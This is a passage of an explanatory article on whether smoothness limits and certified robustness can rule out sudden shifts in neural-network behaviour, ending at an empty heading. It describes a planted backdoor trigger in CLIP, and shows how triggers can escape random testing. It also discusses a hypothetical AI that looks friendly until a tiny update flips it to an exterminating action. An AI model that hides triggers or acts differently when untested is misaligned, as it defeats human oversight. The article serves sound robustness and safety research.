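# Can architecture or smoothness constraints rule out sudden behavioural shifts in neural networks on unfamiliar inputs?

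## What counts as a sudden shift and what a constraint can promise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, as a list of numbers and computes one or more new numbers, called scores. An image classifier computes one score for each class, and a system that controls a robot might compute one for each available action. A separate rule then turns the scores into a decision, usually by choosing the class or action with the highest score.

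Developers train a network by running example inputs through it, measuring the error with a loss function, and shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat these steps many times, usually using stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They then test the network on examples that they kept out of training. Good test results are evidence about how the network behaves on similar inputs, but it may behave quite differently on others.

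Engineers can restrict the function a network computes so that some kinds of misbehaviour are impossible however the network is trained. They can limit how fast its output scores change as the input changes. They can also choose an architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations) that excludes certain functions, or make the network monotonic, meaning that the output never decreases when a chosen input increases and the others stay fixed. How well these restrictions prevent sudden shifts depends on the kind of unfamiliar input and on what counts as sudden.

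### Unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the network err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to Biggio and colleagues, who evaded classifiers this way in 2013, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term. Such inputs are easy to make, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to determine which way to shift each weight. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and change them in the direction that increases the loss. The resulting picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network confidently gives it a wrong label.

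An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data, such as a foggy street for a classifier trained on clear days. Distribution shift means that the inputs a network meets in use differ, as a whole, from those it was trained on. Both can occur without an attacker, and the inputs involved may be far from any training example. An adversarial example, by contrast, is typically a tiny distance from an ordinary input that the network handles correctly. A limit on the network's rate of change bounds how much its output can change over a given distance, so it restricts the output more tightly for adversarial examples than for inputs far from the training data.

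Ordinary testing can miss even nearby failures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on a million points from two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, to tell which sphere each point came from. The network made no errors on 10 million random samples. Yet its decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches, was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, some ending inside the inner sphere and others outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres themselves, but none of the random samples had landed on one.

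A small change to a picture can still alter what people see in it, though. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, also discussed in the essay, trained image classifiers to resist alterations and then altered pictures to fool them. They kept each altered picture within a straight-line distance of 30 from the original, measured between the lists of pixel values. Two pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are typically about 130 apart. The alterations also changed what human subjects reported seeing, while random alterations of the same size did not. So a network whose decision changes over a distance of 30 has not necessarily made a mistake. The sudden shifts that worry people are large changes in score, or changes of decision, that follow from a small or unremarkable change of input. With pictures, a person has to judge which changes are unremarkable.

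### A dispute about gradual change

*Evidence Sets*, a December 2021 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous bayesian_kitten, collected regularities from the machine-learning literature that might bear on the safety of advanced AI. One was the "gradual change bias", the claim that a single SGD update does not dramatically move a network's decision boundary. If this holds, nobody needs to worry that an advanced system will switch to a completely different strategy after an update. bayesian_kitten took the idea from a discussion with Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher who mentored the project, and included it because it seemed intuitive.

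The essayist Gwern disagreed in the comments, on several grounds. Small causes have large effects throughout physics. Adversarial examples show that altering a few pixels can change a network's answer from "cat" to "dog", and Gwern saw no reason to expect an update that changes every weight to be gentler. Actions are also discrete. Suppose a network values two actions, one that exterminates humanity and one that brings about a paradise, at 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 respectively. It takes the second and looks friendly, but a minute adjustment could reverse the order. Finally, Gwern argued that designers often want small changes to have large effects, as when a few typed words completely redirect a language model.

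The author conceded and moved the entry to a list of mistakes with the note "Probably not true". That was right for the claim as worded, but the argument from adversarial examples has a gap, because the post was about changes to the weights and adversarial examples are changes to the input. Suppose a network has one weight *w*, one input *x* and the score *w* times *x*. If *w* is 0.5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the score by 0.05, whatever the input is. Moving the weight by 0.1 moves the score by 0.1 times *x*, which is 10 when *x* is 100. Limiting one sensitivity therefore doesn't limit the other. Researchers also limit sensitivity to the weights, but this requires a separate bound. Brau and colleagues mention work by Béthune and colleagues that does this to protect the privacy of training data. The argument from a near-tie between two actions doesn't have this gap, since a small change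 to either the weights or the input can break the tie.

The exchange also ran together three events that people call sudden. A score can jump. This is what bayesian_kitten wanted to talk about after reading the objection: the interesting claim, on this view, concerns the probabilities before any action is taken, for example whether one update could carry the exterminating action from 0.9% to 51%. (The author thought that this seemed likely.)

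A decision can also flip while the scores hardly move, as in Gwern's example, where the gap is 0.0000002. No constraint on the scores removes flips altogether, because a classifier that gives at least two different answers must switch between them somewhere, and its output changes all at once at that boundary. Brau and colleagues state formally that no classifier except a constant one satisfies a limit on its rate of change. When engineers call a classifier smooth, they mean that its scores are smooth. They can still hope to keep the flips away from the inputs they care about.

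People may also see a change of strategy whether or not anything inside the network changed abruptly. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the next input, so one different choice early in the text can alter everything after it. A few words in a prompt can do the same. bayesian_kitten found this less interesting because different conditions should produce different text, and often they should. The troubling case is a trigger, an input feature that switches a network to behaviour it does not otherwise show. *Evidence Sets* cites an experiment in which researchers planted a trigger in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by corrupting about 150 training images, or 0.005% of the data. The model then assigned any picture with the trigger overlaid to a class the attackers had chosen.

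This sort of abruptness also depends on what one measures. The post's author later added an entry on "grokking", in which networks that learn modular arithmetic first memorise their examples and, much later in training, rather abruptly begin to solve new ones. A limit on how scores vary with the input does not restrict this shift, because it happens over training time while the test questions stay the same.

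### Continuous, but how steep?

The standard measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). For a network with scores $F(x)$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfies

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where the double bars stand for distance. If $L$ is 2 and two inputs lie 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.2. For a single differentiable score, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, $L$ is the length of the steepest gradient anywhere in the input space. One very steep spot, in a region that no test ever visits, is enough to make it large.

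A function with a finite Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot jump, and most standard networks already have a finite $L$. A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of these steps has a finite Lipschitz constant (for ReLU it is 1), and the product of the constants is an upper bound on the network's $L$. Attention layers, the core of today's language models, are an exception. They are continuous, but their steepness has no upper limit over all possible inputs.

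Most networks are known to be continuous, so the remaining question is how large $L$ is. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but $L$ may be far lower. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each, for example, give a bound of 1,024. Brau and colleagues measured how the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, changes around one small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test set. In a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, the margin fell from a seemingly safe 10.2 at the photograph to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. At ordinary resolution, a slope that steep is indistinguishable from a discontinuity. In a second network, built so that $L$ is at most 1, the margin fell slowly, and the photograph had a certified radius of about 0.24, a distance within which the decision provably cannot change.

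Useful protection needs a wide margin between the actions' values as well as a small $L$. Suppose that, in some network, the difference between the values of Gwern's two actions has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is a strict limit by current standards. Because the two values are nearly tied, their ranking is guaranteed only against input changes smaller than 0.0000002.

Some widely used networks can jump. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each input and activates only the top few. When two experts tie for the last place, an arbitrarily small change in the input can swap one for the other. *ReMoE* (2024) traces the jump to the gate, which sets every value below the *k*-th largest to zero, however large that value was. Exact ties are vanishingly rare, as *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*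 (2026) proves, but inputs near a tie are unstable, and an input that drifts at random will almost surely hit a tie in finite time. A small change in the weights can also make the output jump. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example with two experts whose outputs are always +1 and −1. The gate's score changes at most three-quarters as fast as its parameter, yet the output still flips from one value to the other. A network made of smooth parts can therefore still jump if it makes a hard choice between them. The remedy in *ReMoE* is to fix the cut-off at zero, so that an expert's contribution has already shrunk to nothing when it switches off.

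### Penalty, construction and checking

Methods for achieving a property such as a small $L$ differ greatly in what they guarantee. The method that needs the least computation is a smoothness penalty, a term added to the training loss that discourages steep changes at the training inputs. It guarantees nothing at other inputs, because a network can be flat at every training example and steep in between. Other penalties act on the weights. In their Parseval networks, Cisse and colleagues penalised each layer's weight matrix for departing from orthogonality, because an orthogonal matrix preserves distances and so has a constant of exactly 1. If training drove that penalty to zero, the limit would be exact. Brau and colleagues explain that in practice there is only enough computation for a few correction steps after each update, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal, with no strict limit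 on $L$. Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on altered inputs, also improves results without a guarantee.

A bound on the Lipschitz constant can be built into the architecture, so that it holds for every input and for any weights training might reach. One simple method divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Each layer then has a constant of at most 1, and so does a chain of them. The guarantee also covers unfamiliar inputs, though how useful it is far from the training data is a separate question.

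A checking program takes a finished network, an input and a distance, and tries to prove that no change to the input within that distance alters the network's decision. An exact check of a ReLU network can take too long to be practical as the network grows, so practical checkers use approximations and sometimes return "unknown". A successful proof covers only inputs within the given distance of the one checked.

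Brau and colleagues stress that whether a network is robust is independent of whether its robustness can be proved. Heavy training on varied data may make a network very hard to fool without providing any way to prove it. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but if that distance is small, the formula proves only that the decision is fragile. A proof of stability also doesn't show that the output is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a lorry for open sky, a certified radius guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every input within that radius.

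Even a construction's guarantee depends on the software that implements it, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method for certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed inside the supposedly safe distance. A common way of estimating the largest singular value has a related flaw: it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the computed $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

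## What a limit on the rate of change implies, near the data and far from it

A certified radius is quick to calculate from the margin at an input and the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this calculation to certify image classifiers that were too large or complicated for the checking programs of the time.

### The certificate

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the scores 3.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.2 for "lorry", so it chooses "cat" with a margin of 2. For an altered photograph to get a different answer, another score has to at least equal the cat score. The smallest change that does this lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 1, so that both are 2.0. By Pythagoras, the list of scores has then moved a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.41. The scores can move at most $L$ times as far as the photograph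 does, so the photograph must have moved at least 1.41 if $L$ is 1, and at least 0.141 if $L$ is 10.

The same steps work for any margin $m$. The top two scores each move by $m/2$, the list of scores moves by $m/\sqrt{2}$, and so no alteration shorter than

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the decision. The remaining classes don't matter, because they have more ground to make up than the runner-up. Luo and colleagues state the result for other ways of measuring distance too, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, give a proof. If distance means the largest change in any single input number, for example, the radius is $m/(2L)$, with $L$ measured in the same way.

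This radius is the largest that $L$ and the scores alone can guarantee, because Zhang and colleagues describe a function with the same scores and the same $L$ whose decision changes at exactly the distance $r$. A particular network's decision usually stays the same further out. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much further for an image classifier trained in the ordinary way. Their computed $L$ was about 40 times too large, and using the steepest slope anywhere, rather than the steepest near the photograph, shrank the radius by a further factor of 1.13. Even with both corrected, the smallest alteration that an attack found was 1.82 times the radius. Together, these factors put the successful attack about 80 times as far out as the certified radius. They are rough, since the researchers may not have found the steepest gradients, but the overestimate of $L$ clearly accounts for most of the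 gap.

That overestimate comes from multiplying the layers' constants. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite measurements in which the product exceeds better estimates by factors from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. In a small example they give, one ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1,000, and a second multiplies the result by −1,000. The product of the constants is a million, but the true constant is 0 because the first unit never outputs a negative number, so the second always outputs zero.

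The formula can be applied to the comparison that Brau and colleagues made on one CIFAR-10 photograph. A margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ per unit of distance. The ResNet-56 lost a margin of 10.2 within about 0.07, so its $L$ must be at least 103. For the network with $L$ at most 1, the certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Although its margin was thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's, its prediction was guaranteed to stay the same over more than three times the distance.

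A small $L$ does not by itself protect a network, as *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) explains. If all the scores of a network with a finite constant $L$ are divided by $L$, the new network has a constant of 1 and makes exactly the same decisions, including the wrong ones on adversarial examples. Its margins shrink by the same factor, so its certified radii don't change either. Béthune and colleagues also trained a network with $L$ at most 1 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, after assigning the labels at random. It reached 99.96% accuracy, so the limit on $L$ did not prevent it from drawing the very convoluted boundary that random labels require. Protection depends on the ratio of margin to $L$, and developers have to train for a large ratio as well as limit $L$.

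### Why decisions still flip

A limit on how fast a classifier's scores change cannot limit how fast its decision changes. Suppose the classifier labels two inputs differently, say one as a cat and the other as a dog. If the straight line between them is split at its midpoint, at least one half has different labels at its two ends, whatever label the midpoint gets. That half can be split in the same way, and after 20 halvings the two ends are about a million times closer together than at the start but still have different labels. The halving can continue indefinitely, so the label changes by a whole step over an arbitrarily short distance, and no finite $L$ can bound its rate of change.

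The certificate is consistent with this. At a boundary between two classes, the top two scores are equal, so the margin and the certified radius are both zero.

Training can push the boundary away from chosen inputs, but the distance between differently labelled inputs limits how far. If a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog lie 1 apart and the classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 1. Otherwise some picture between them would have to be labelled both cat and dog. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe an extreme case in their training method, in which the developer chooses a target radius and the loss penalises any training image that falls short. If the target is far too large, the best available solution is a constant function, which never flips because it gives every picture the same label, and is therefore useless as a classifier.

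Letting a classifier decline to answer makes some flips less dangerous. Brau and colleagues describe how GloRo, the certified-training method whose code had the rounding errors, adds an output for declining. That output's score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius the developer wants, so it wins exactly when the classifier cannot certify that radius. Every picture the system labels "cat" is then at least $2\varepsilon$ from every picture it labels "dog". A tiny change can still flip the system from "cat" to declining. A robot that stops whenever its controller declines might therefore stop abruptly, but a change smaller than $2\varepsilon$ could not switch it from steering left to steering right.

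### Narrow triggers

A small $L$ does exclude one kind of trigger, the kind that works only at an isolated point. Suppose some unwanted behaviour occurs whenever a particular score $s$ rises above a threshold $t$, and that at one input $x$ the score exceeds the threshold by $h$. At any other input $x'$, a distance $d$ away, the score has fallen by at most $Ld$, so

$$s(x') \ge t + h - Ld.$$

The score stays above $t$ wherever the distance $d$ from $x$ is less than $h/L$, so the unwanted behaviour occurs throughout a ball of radius $h/L$ around $x$. If the score at $x$ exceeds the threshold by 5, the ball has a radius of 5 when $L$ is 1, but only 0.05 when $L$ is 100. The limit also keeps triggers away from ordinary inputs. If the score is 3 below the threshold at an ordinary photograph and 5 above it at the trigger, the two must lie at least $8/L$ apart.

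A limit on $L$ makes it possible in principle to rule out such a ball by testing. If every possible input lies within a distance $r$ of some tested input, and every tested score is more than $Lr$ below the threshold, then no trigger exists. With one input number between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced tests put every possible value within 0.05 of a tested one. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Testing every combination of ten settings per number would take $10^{3072}$ tests, and some pictures would still lie 2.8 from the nearest tested one. A ball of radius 1 fills less than one part in $10^{3000}$ of the space of possible CIFAR-10 pictures, so a trigger can be wide enough to satisfy the limit and still be practically impossible to find by random sampling.

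Many realistic triggers are also far from the clean input in Euclidean distance. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white moves a picture by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, and adding a white square of four by four pixels to a black background moves it by 6.9. A network with $L$ equal to 1 could then change a score by as much as 6.9, which is plenty for a trigger. The trigger that attackers planted in CLIP was also an overlay. A small $L$ rules out a trigger hidden in faint noise much more readily than one printed visibly on part of the image.

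### What the data leave open

Each guarantee so far starts from an input on which someone has run the network. Developers also want to know what good behaviour on the data implies for inputs that nobody has tried.

Suppose a score has the constant $L$ and takes the values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at the data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A new input $x$ lies at distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from them. The first data point confines the score at $x$ to between $y_1 - Ld_1$ and $y_1 + Ld_1$. The second confines it to between $y_2 - Ld_2$ and $y_2 + Ld_2$, and so on. All of these hold together, so

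$$\max_i\,(y_i - L d_i) \;\le\; F(x) \;\le\; \min_i\,(y_i + L d_i).$$

Mathematicians call the two ends the McShane–Whitney bounds. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) build a forecasting method on these bounds in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* and apply it to breeding records from pig farms.

The data and $L$ cannot narrow the range further, because the lower and upper bounds are both functions that fit all the data and obey the limit. The lower bound can be built by placing an upright cone at each data point, with its tip at height $y_i$ and sides that fall away with slope $L$, and taking the highest cone surface at each input. The result is never steeper than $L$, since no cone is. It also passes through every tip, because a cone could cover another's tip only if the two data points differed by more than the limit permits. The upper bound is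 the same construction upside down. Any fixed blend of the two bounds, such as the function halfway between them, also fits the data and obeys the limit.

The range of possible scores can widen quickly away from the data. Suppose $L$ is 1 and the data are a score of 0 at the input 0 and a score of 0.5 at the input 1. At the input 0.5, the score must lie between 0 and 0.5. At the input 10, it can be anything from −8.5 to 9.5. The width of the range is at most $2L$ times the distance to the nearest data point. The range at the input 10 reaches that maximum, since it is 18 wide and the nearest data point is 9 away.

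For a safety argument, the upper end of the range is often what matters. Suppose the score for a harmful action is −1 at every training input, the network acts when the score passes 0, and $L$ is 1. At an input 0.9 from the nearest training example, the score is at most −0.1, so the network will not act. At a distance of 5, the score could be as high as 4. Adding training examples would lower that bound only if one of them were closer to the input.

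A real network may still behave predictably at a distance of 5. The range contains well-behaved functions as well as erratic ones, and the training method may strongly favour the well-behaved ones, but a limit on $L$ gives no reason to expect that it will. Sanjuan and colleagues treat the width of the range as a measure of how firmly the data determine a prediction, and a system could use this width to decide when to abstain.

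Running the network on the strange input gives its actual score there. The certificate then applies around that input as it does around any other, but it doesn't show that the decision is right.

### Distances in proportion

How much this matters depends on how far apart inputs are in practice, and everyday changes to a picture cover long distances. Researchers commonly report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of that size could shift a single colour value of one pixel by 36 grey levels out of 255, or shift all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a grey level each, which no one could see.

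If no value in the same picture is close to the maximum, brightening every value by 0.1, as a slightly longer exposure might, moves the picture by $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. That is some 39 times the usual radius. A classifier with $L$ equal to 1 would need a margin of 7.8 to guarantee its decision over that distance, and the one that Brau and colleagues tested had a margin of about 0.34 on their photograph. The same uniform change moves a larger picture further. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, a picture contains 150,528 values, and a uniform change of less than one grey level moves it by 1.

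| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | Distance moved | Multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by one grey level | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1.7 | 12 |
| Every value brightened by 0.1 | 5.5 | 39 |
| One-pixel black and white stripes moved sideways by one pixel | 55 | 393 |

The last row is an artificial case. Moving the stripes by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the two pictures are as far apart as any two CIFAR-10 pictures can be, even though they look the same to a person.

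These changes need not alter the classifier's decision. Ordinary networks cope well with modest changes of brightness because their training data contained pictures of varying brightness. But the guarantee stops long before the change is complete, and beyond that point evidence about the classifier's behaviour has to come from testing.

Measuring distance differently does not remove the difficulty. If distance means the largest change in any one value, brightening a picture by 0.1 is a distance of only 0.1. But that change can still move the scores of a network with a Euclidean $L$ of 1 by 5.5, so the network's constant under this measure can be as high as 55, which offsets the shorter distance. The stripes are also as far apart under this measure as two pictures can be.

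Text needs its own measure of distance, because words don't form a continuous scale. Brau and colleagues point to work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who certify that a text classifier's answer will stay the same under up to a given number of edits to the input tokens. A certificate for one edit covers many spelling mistakes, but it also covers inserting "not", which often should change the classifier's answer.

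### When outputs become inputs

All of this concerns a network that is run once per input, but many systems feed a network's outputs back in. A robot's planner, for example, may use a network to predict the next state of the world, then run the network on that prediction to get the following state. If each step can multiply a difference by up to $L$, then $n$ steps can multiply it by up to $L^n$. With $L$ equal to 1.1, 50 steps can multiply a difference by up to 117. With $L$ equal to 1, the difference can't grow, and with $L$ equal to 0.9, it shrinks to about a two-hundredth of its size or less. Kuang and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer a constant of at most 1 when a network has to learn how a system changes over time.

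A learned model also makes a fresh mistake at each step. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total. If the model's error in a single step is never more than $\Delta$, then after $n$ steps with a fixed sequence of actions the error is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}),$$

where $K$ is the smaller of two Lipschitz constants, the model's and the real world's. The proof compares two steps at a time. The error already present grows by at most a factor of $K$, the new step adds at most $\Delta$, and the sum builds up from there. With a one-step error of 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 11.6 when $K$ is 1.1. It is 0.5 when $K$ is 1 and just under 0.1 when $K$ is 0.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar rough formula for constants above 1 and names short prediction chains as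 one common remedy.

Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for some models, namely deterministic linear ones. But it rests on the strong assumption that the one-step error stays below $\Delta$ at every state, including states unlike anything in the training data. The McShane–Whitney bounds show that a limit on $L$ and a good fit to the data do not guarantee this for states far from the data. A chain of predictions that drifts away from familiar states may therefore lose the accuracy that the formula assumes.

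When a system acts, feedback runs through the world as well as through the network. Suppose a controller has $L = 1$, and the world on its own shrinks any difference between two states to 0.9 times its size at each step. A difference between two actions adds 0.2 times its size to the difference between the next two states. Each step can then multiply a difference by $0.9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.1$, which again compounds to a factor of about 117 over 50 steps. This growth comes from connecting the controller to the world, since neither amplifies differences on its own. A limit on the network's $L$ therefore has to take account of the world in which the network will operate.

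*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a stronger result about controllers that learn by copying an expert. It assumes that the expert is smooth and deterministic, and that disturbances die away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even so, there are tasks in which every smooth, deterministic imitator can have a larger error in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result holds for any learning method that uses only recordings of the expert.

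The proof uses two possible worlds that the learner cannot tell apart from its data. Each world has its own expert, who keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy neither expert well. Any smooth imitator that copies well enough on the recorded states makes at least one of the worlds unstable, so small errors there grow from step to step. In a simulation of such a task, the learned controllers ended up further off course than a controller that applied no input.

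Smoothness is part of the problem here. Simchowitz and colleagues show that imitators can avoid the result by being non-smooth, by using randomness that depends on the state, or by committing to several actions at a time. Copying also works when the expert's recordings cover the surrounding states widely enough. The theorem is about a worst case, and many real tasks will be easier. But it rules out the general argument that a smooth controller in a stable world, trained to copy a smooth expert, must stay close to what the expert would do.

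The formula does not apply to systems that choose among separate options at each step, such as language models, because a decision has no finite Lipschitz constant. But imitation theory is more encouraging for these systems. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the learner can match the expert's choice exactly most of the time, which an imitator with continuous actions almost never does. Earlier theorems show that the learner's total error then grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

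## Theorems on whether accurate, smooth and checkable networks exist

A small Lipschitz constant is only useful in a classifier that is also accurate and has wide margins. By 2019 several researchers had suggested that image classifiers could not have all three properties at once. Theorists have since learned much about when such networks exist, how large they must be, how many training examples it takes to find one, and how hard it is to check a trained network.

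### Accurate and smooth classifiers exist

The distance between differently labelled pictures limits their certified radii. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close such pictures come to each other, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pictures | Usual limit on attacks | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training pair with different labels |
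|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distance between classes is at least three times the distance that attacks usually move an image, except for a few images in the last two datasets that are extremely noisy or are duplicates with conflicting labels.

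Yang and colleagues then prove that such a gap is enough for an accurate and smooth classifier to exist. Suppose pictures of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. The classifier measures a picture's distance to the nearest possible picture of each class, such as cat or dog, and chooses the class with the shortest distance. A real cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from every other class, so the classifier is accurate. After a change smaller than $r$, the picture is still less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from the rest, so the decision stays the same. Every real picture therefore has a radius of $r$, which for CIFAR-10 would be about 0.106. The classifier is also smooth, because the distances change no faster than the picture does.

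The theorem proves that the classifier exists, but nobody can build it directly, because that would require a list of every possible picture of a cat. The proof also assumes that the gap between classes in the datasets holds for every picture the classifier will be given. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that near-identical pictures from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain hardly any. The theorem guarantees very little far from the data. The classifier labels a screen of static with whichever class is nearest, and a modest change to the static could make another class nearest.

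Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed data on which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. Their classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds with no gap between them, so the two results don't conflict. Accuracy and robustness do conflict when the robustness required is more than the gap allows. Béthune and colleagues look for the classifier with the largest average certified radius, counting the radius as negative wherever the classifier is wrong. They prove that this classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap.

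### Building smooth functions out of layers

Limiting every layer's constant to 1 keeps the whole network's $L$ at most 1, but with ReLU activations it also excludes some simple functions. One is the absolute value $|x|$, even though it never changes faster than its input. An ordinary network can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, but each of the two layers then has a constant of $\sqrt{2}$, and scaling both down to 1 leaves only $|x|/2$.

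Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that adding more layers of this kind never fully solves the problem. A network has a slope of 1 everywhere only if each layer preserves the full slope. A ReLU does this only where its input is positive, and a ReLU whose input is always positive leaves it unchanged. Such a network can therefore have a slope of 1 everywhere only if it computes a linear function.

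The remedy is an activation that sorts numbers instead of cutting them off. The simplest version, MaxMin, takes two numbers and puts the larger one first. To compute $|x|$, a first layer produces $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$. MaxMin sorts these into $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$. A last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$ to get $|x|$. Each of these three steps has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

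Anil and colleagues prove that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded region of inputs. They use a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which requires the family of networks to have two properties. The pointwise maximum and minimum of any two functions in the family must also belong to it, which sorting makes easy, and some function in the family must pass through any two points that the slope limit allows. The proof assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit after the first layer. They left open whether the result also holds when the limit is on each matrix's largest singular value, which is easier to train with.

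The choice of activation function makes a large difference in practice. Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks to approximate a cone with 128 inputs. On a measure where a perfect fit scores 1, the ReLU network scored 0.51, the MaxMin network scored 0.87, and a network that sorted all the values in each layer scored 1.00. With 512 inputs, the ReLU network's score fell to 0.46 and the MaxMin network's to 0.72.

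Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove a similar theorem for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input. In general the constant of such a layer can be as high as 1 plus the constant of the correction. They use the layer

$$x - \tau W^{\top}\,\text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 2/\|W\|^2,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$, and this layer never has a constant above 1. With a single input number, $W = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, it computes $-|x|$. One version of the theorem needs both wide and deep networks. Another keeps the width fixed by inserting extra linear maps with limited weights, and developers can train it with standard software.

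Standard attention, used in the transformers behind today's language models, has no finite $L$. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) therefore redesigns the attention layer along the same lines. For a fixed context, the output changes no faster than the token being processed. There is also a finite bound on how fast the output changes with the context, but it may be well above 1 and depends on the region of inputs and the number of layers. This second bound matters more for prompts that redirect a model.

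Limits are hardest to combine with useful functions when distance means the largest change in any one input. Zhang and colleagues showed this with logical functions, such as telling whether any of $d$ on-off inputs is on. Taking the largest input solves this task with a radius of 1/2. The radius is at most $1/(2d)$ for a network in which the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most 1 and each activation acts on one unit at a time. To see why, consider how far each unit moves when all inputs are off and a single one is turned on. This gives $d$ movements per unit, one for each input. In the first layer, a unit's movements are its weights, so their sizes add up to at most 1. The activation can't enlarge them, and the next layer only takes weighted averages, so the sizes of the final score's $d$ movements also add up to at most 1. At least one of them is therefore no larger than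 $1/d$, which limits the radius to half that.

With 3,072 inputs that is 0.00016, far below the usual attack limit of 0.031. The argument does not apply to sorting, because sorting compares units with each other and can find the largest of 3,072 numbers in 12 rounds of pairwise comparison. A poor certified radius can therefore result from the choice of activation and be weak evidence about the task.

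The flexibility of sorting networks is a disadvantage when the aim is to rule out sudden shifts far from the data. These networks can approximate both McShane–Whitney bounds, which are the highest and lowest functions that fit the data within the limit on $L$. Within a bounded region, the architecture therefore rules out nothing that this limit doesn't already rule out.

### Whether high dimensions make errors unavoidable

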